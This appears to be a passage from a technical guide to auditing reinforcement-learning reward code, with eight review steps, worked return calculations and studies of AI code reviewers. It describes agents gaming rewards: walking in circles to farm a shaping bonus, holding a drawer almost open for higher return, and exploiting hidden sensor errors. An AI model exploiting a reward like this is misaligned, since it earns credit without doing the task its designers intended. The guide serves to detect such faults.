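A reviewer who only reads a reward program will mostly check whether the code looks sensible, as Eureka's backwards speed penalty did. Following a fixed order of steps makes it harder to skip the arithmetic. The eight steps here draw on methods that researchers have tested individually but apparently never together. The first five don't require training a new agent.

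### Step 1: Rank a few trajectories before reading the code

Before reading the code, the reviewer ranks about a dozen recorded runs from best to worst, because someone who reads the code first may come to accept whatever it rewards as the goal. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of runs, and produced theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs correlated closely with scores based on 1,200, but a robot hand can fail in many more ways, so it may need more than 12.

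To calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a script computes the return of each run and compares every pair that the person ranked:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only by the person.

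Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A fourth option, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked, but would order the other five of the six pairs as the reward does. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67.

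Changing the return for a crash to −100 would lower the risky policy's return to −1 and raise the coefficient to 1. But a car that crashed on 9% of trips would still have a higher return than a parked one (0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 100 = 0.1). The coefficient would not reflect this because it measures agreement only on the pairs that somebody ranked.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the runs start from the same states and continue indefinitely. Reviewers therefore avoid some false alarms, such as one about the robot hand that receives 0.9 per step for doing nothing. If the runs start from different states, shaping can change their order. The coefficient helped practitioners in both user studies, but reviewers can't use it to find a fault in behaviour that none of the ranked runs contain.

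### Step 2: List every input and dependency

The reviewer lists each variable in the reward code with its unit and source, including variables inside any functions the code calls. The reviewer also records the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run, which are usually set outside the reward function. Published work often leaves these out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars in detail, and only one fully described the reward function and all three settings. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the papers' authors.

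Comparing the list of inputs with the intention can reveal a missing input. If nothing in a driving reward measures passenger comfort, for example, the car gets no penalty for braking hard. The comparison can also reveal double counting, as when a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car. Knox and colleagues treat missing and redundant inputs as warning signs to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

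The reviewer should also check how the program handles errors. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, used fixed rules to scan for code that hides its own failures, for example by reporting success after an operation has failed. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in 955 AI-written files, compared with 0.242 in 955 human-written ones. These are pattern matches in general software, and not all of them are defects. Hidden errors can be harmful in a reward program because an agent may benefit from causing them. For example, if the function returns 0 when a distance reading fails and the reward is otherwise negative, the agent gains by making the reading fail.

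The list shows what can affect the reward, but not whether each input pushes it the right way.

### Step 3: Test each component

Each component needs tests of four properties:

- **Sign:** a penalty lowers the total reward.
- **Range:** the value stays within the limits the designer expected.
- **Monotonicity:** the value moves in only one direction as its input rises. Eureka's speed penalty fails this test.
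- **Symmetry:** two descriptions of the same situation earn the same reward. Eureka's rotation term fails this one.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends also testing the whole reward on hand-made good, bad and near-miss cases before training. Otherwise, a faulty reward is easy to mistake for an agent failing to learn.

Software can run such tests on every candidate. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic audit of 174 generated programs that control a simulated steel-rolling mill. These programs choose actions rather than compute rewards, but like generated rewards, they are short Python functions. The audit starts with 29 checks of code structure in eight categories, such as whether the program could divide by zero. It then tests 11 requirements using 207 test inputs and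 Z3, a program that searches for mathematical proofs and counterexamples. To test monotonicity, the audit makes two symbolic copies of a program, gives one a higher input, and uses Z3 to look for a case where the output moves the wrong way.

The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program, and Z3 proved three safety requirements for all 174. On the rule that rolling speed should not rise with force, it found proofs for only 45 programs and counterexamples for 2, which left 127 to be checked on test inputs. Reward programs often contain exponentials, which Z3 handles poorly, so auditing them would probably also rely mostly on test inputs.

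An audit can only find violations of written requirements. The best of the 174 programs passed every safety requirement but got stuck when it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm. The final pass could remove at most 3.4 mm, and the slab, at 5.400015 mm, was too thick by a rounding error. The program requested a 0.5 mm pass, which the simulator ignores, and repeated the request until the run ended. None of the 11 requirements covered making progress.

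The audit software also had bugs. An early version used out-of-date values, so its proofs that 63 programs met one requirement were invalid. Reviewers can guard against such bugs by first running their tests on reward code with a known fault.

### Step 4: Compute returns for success, idling and shortcuts

Whether the drawer reward from earlier (0.3 · reach + 1.0 · open − 0.01 · effort) favours opening the drawer over a whole run depends on when the run ends. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.99, no time limit and negligible effort. The arm can open the drawer in 20 steps and starts at the handle, except in the case where it stays far away.

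| Behaviour | Return if the run ends when the drawer is fully open | Return if the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stays far from the handle | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the handle of the shut drawer | 30 | 30 |
| Opens the drawer fully | 15 | 121 |
| Opens it 95% of the way and holds it there | 117 | 117 |

If opening the drawer ends the run, an agent that opens it earns half as much reward as one that does nothing at the handle. The fault comes from how the reward and the stopping rule combine, so nobody could find it by reading the reward code alone.

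Knox and colleagues made a similar comparison for published driving rewards. For nine of the ten papers, they could estimate the return for a car that stays parked and for one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return.

The other two passed that test but failed a stricter one, which asks how much risk a reward accepts. The researchers look for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have equal returns:

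G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With returns of 0, 10 and −50, p is 50/60, or 83%, so driving pays unless more than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert this to distance by multiplying the length of a trip by p/(1 − p) + 0.5. If trips are 10 km long, the example reward accepts a crash every 55 km. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest accepted crashes 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

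The example reward would need to give a crash a return of about −100,000 to allow only one crash per 100,000 km. A designer might object that such a large penalty would teach an agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty to its full size during training.

These calculations cover only the shortcuts that a reviewer thinks of.

### Step 5: Check whether shaping terms are potential-based

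Knox and colleagues judged that the reward functions in 13 of 19 driving papers included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as rewards for the intended results. They examined eight of these papers closely, and none separated the hints from the task reward or discussed whether the hints were safe to add.

A reviewer can test whether a shaping term is potential-based by comparing two runs with the same start, end and length. If the term is potential-based, its discounted sum is the same for both. Wang and colleagues describe a generated reward that gives the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Walking in a circle back to the start earns this bonus repeatedly, while turning on the spot for the same number of steps earns none, so the term isn't potential-based. The trained agent did walk in circles, and it completed the task only about 5% of the time.

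A one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key is less dangerous because the agent can't collect it again. But it still differs from a potential-based bonus, which would subtract the 0.2 when the agent drops the key or the run ends.

Many useful shaping terms fail this test, so failing it is not a reason to reject a reward. When a term fails, the reviewer should return to step 4 and calculate whether the bonuses can exceed the reward for finishing. Passing the test does not show that the task reward is correct.

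### Step 6: Log components during training

Verma trained a language model to answer questions by searching, with a reward that summed terms for correct answers, use of sources, low cost and little repetition. The share of exactly correct answers fell while the other terms improved, so the total reward showed no sign of a problem throughout training. Verma recommends saving the full text of each run together with the value of every reward term.

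Wang and colleagues use training results to repair rewards automatically. A language model writes a shaping reward, and an agent trains on it for 500 short runs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, a script warns that the agent may be collecting reward without finishing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then revises the reward code, up to three times. The table shows success rates on two grid-world tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5.

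| Method | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One generated program | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with results and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list seems to have accounted for much of the improvement, because the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. Revision also helped less when the first prompt already contained the list and a full description of the environment. Across three language models and two tasks, the average success rate rose in five of the six comparisons and fell in one, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest rise was for Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, from 84.2% to 99.9%.

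The warnings can do harm when they don't suit the task. Tasks in which a robot runs have no success signal, so the script recorded a success rate of zero alongside a high reward and warned of a fault every time. The language model responded by removing useful reward terms. A person reading the log can make the same mistake. They also can't find a problem in a log of reward components if none of the components measures it.

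### Step 7: Watch the trained policy

If the policy does something undesirable, the reviewer needs to know whether the reward or the training caused it. Knox and colleagues suggest making the smallest change to the recorded run that removes the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and corrected runs. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour. If the corrected run has the higher return, the agent probably hasn't learned well enough, and editing the reward may not help.

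The reviewer should also watch the policy in conditions outside the range used in training. The steel-rolling program that got stuck had done best in the eight situations used in the search, but failed to finish in 5 of 42 tests outside that range. The reviewer also needs measurements, because video doesn't show some harm, such as the 3 kilonewtons of force on the patient's arm.

### Step 8: Record the approval and repeat after each edit

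Each approval should list the reviewer and the exact versions of the reward, the environment, the training settings and any neural network that the reward calls. Verma stores the reward's version number with every logged run, so that old results can still be interpreted after the reward is edited. Such a record would also have made it easier to notice that GPT-4 had dropped a penalty from the humanoid's reward.

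After an edit, the reviewer can reuse the ranked trajectories and rerun the tests from steps 3 to 5 in seconds. Training takes longer, and one new run rarely settles whether the edit helped. Verma gives the usual formula for the number of runs needed for each version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the improvement to detect. If σ is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs per version, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 100. Wang and colleagues' results on KeyCorridor had a standard deviation of 28.5 points, so even a 20-point improvement would take about 32 runs per version to detect. More runs can't reveal a problem that the success measure leaves out.

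### Which steps work on a learned reward

Knox and colleagues note that their eight checks also apply to learned rewards. Several of the checks need only the reward's output.

| Step | On a learned reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Rank trajectories | Works unchanged |
| 2. List inputs | Works for the code around the network, but doesn't show which inputs matter |
| 3. Test components | Works on the total for chosen inputs, with no formula to suggest which ones |
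| 4. Compute returns | Works on recorded or simulated runs |
| 5. Check shaping | Can show that a reward is not pure shaping, but can't separate shaping from the rest |
| 6. Log components | Only the total is available, unless the model has named outputs |
| 7. Watch the policy | Works unchanged |
| 8. Record and repeat | Works, but every retraining calls for a full set of new tests |

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare learned rewards with the environment's own reward. Muslimani and colleagues train reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, including for different driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A high score on the training comparisons is weak evidence for such models, so a reviewer needs to rank runs that were not used in training.

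### What AI reviewers can and cannot do

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers in November 2026 on 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. Every change had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code, reviewed each change at three levels of effort. The table leaves out medium effort.

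| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low effort | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

The error rates may overstate how often the reviewers were wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the problem description may not have required what the stricter test checked. The description clearly required it for only six, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those. The study also had no human reviewers for comparison and included no reward code.

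Even so, an AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that code is correct, and its comments are more useful than its verdict. In 111 of the 290 cases where a model accepted a wrong change, its own comments described the defect. Counting these along with the rejections that named the defect, 52% of reviews of wrong changes identified the problem, while only 41% rejected the change. (Language models did this classification, and no person checked it.)

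Reviewers can also ask for evidence that is quick to check. In 216 of the 232 rejections, the model gave a concrete input with its result, or a command it had run. Someone reviewing reward code could ask for two situations that the program ranks in the wrong order, then confirm the rewards with a calculator.

A second review is more useful when it comes from a different model. When Opus reviewed 20 changes again at high effort, it never changed its verdict. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but together they rejected 34. Rule-based scanners are also useful. When Parris had a language model look for code that hides failures, the model reported one finding for every 44 from the rule-based scanner, though some of the scanner's findings may have been harmless.

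Whether a defect matters often depends on what people want. A language model can calculate that a driving reward allows a crash every 55 km, but somebody responsible for the car has to decide what rate is acceptable. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators may disagree about that rate. People also have to approve the ranking in step 1, decide whether the list of inputs omits something they care about, and take responsibility for running the policy on a real machine.

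### Where to spend limited time

Eureka writes 400 programs per task. Checking them all would take 20 seconds at the speed of the checks by Siboni and colleagues. At the prices in the Django study, having an AI review all 400 would cost about $3 with Haiku at high effort and $48 with Opus.

Reviewers' time is most useful on the parts that all the candidates share, such as the task metric and the stopping rule, because a mistake there affects the whole search, while a mistake in one discarded program affects nothing. The winning program comes next and needs all eight steps. A program that scores well on the metric but badly on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is also worth reviewing, because the disagreement points to a flaw in the metric, the ranking or the program. Reviewers should keep some ranked runs out of the search, since selecting for a high coefficient may favor programs that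 fit only the runs used in the search.

Counting automatic warnings is a poor way to choose what to read. Siboni and colleagues found that better programs had slightly more warnings, because they were longer.

Marking the riskiest parts of the code may work better. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with 17 practitioners to design a tool that shows the risk of each file and line, so reviewers can start with an overview and then look closely at the riskiest parts. Of 43 people who later saw an animated demonstration, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. Nobody has tested whether it would help reviewers find more faults. In a reward program, the riskiest lines would include exponentials with a minus sign in front, conditions that replace the running total, and calls to neural networks.

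With one working day for a search of 400 programs, a reasonable split might be:

- two hours to rank recorded runs and write down the properties to test
- one hour to check the task metric and the code that ends a run
- two hours to examine the winning program
- one hour for two or three programs on which the metric and the coefficient disagree
- two hours to watch the trained policy, including in unfamiliar conditions

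The best split between reading reward code and watching trained policies depends on the task. For a one-legged hopping robot, Wang and colleagues attribute only about 7% of the variation in results to the choice of reward program, although the estimate is very uncertain. For such a task, a reviewer should spend less time reading code and more time watching policies from several training runs.
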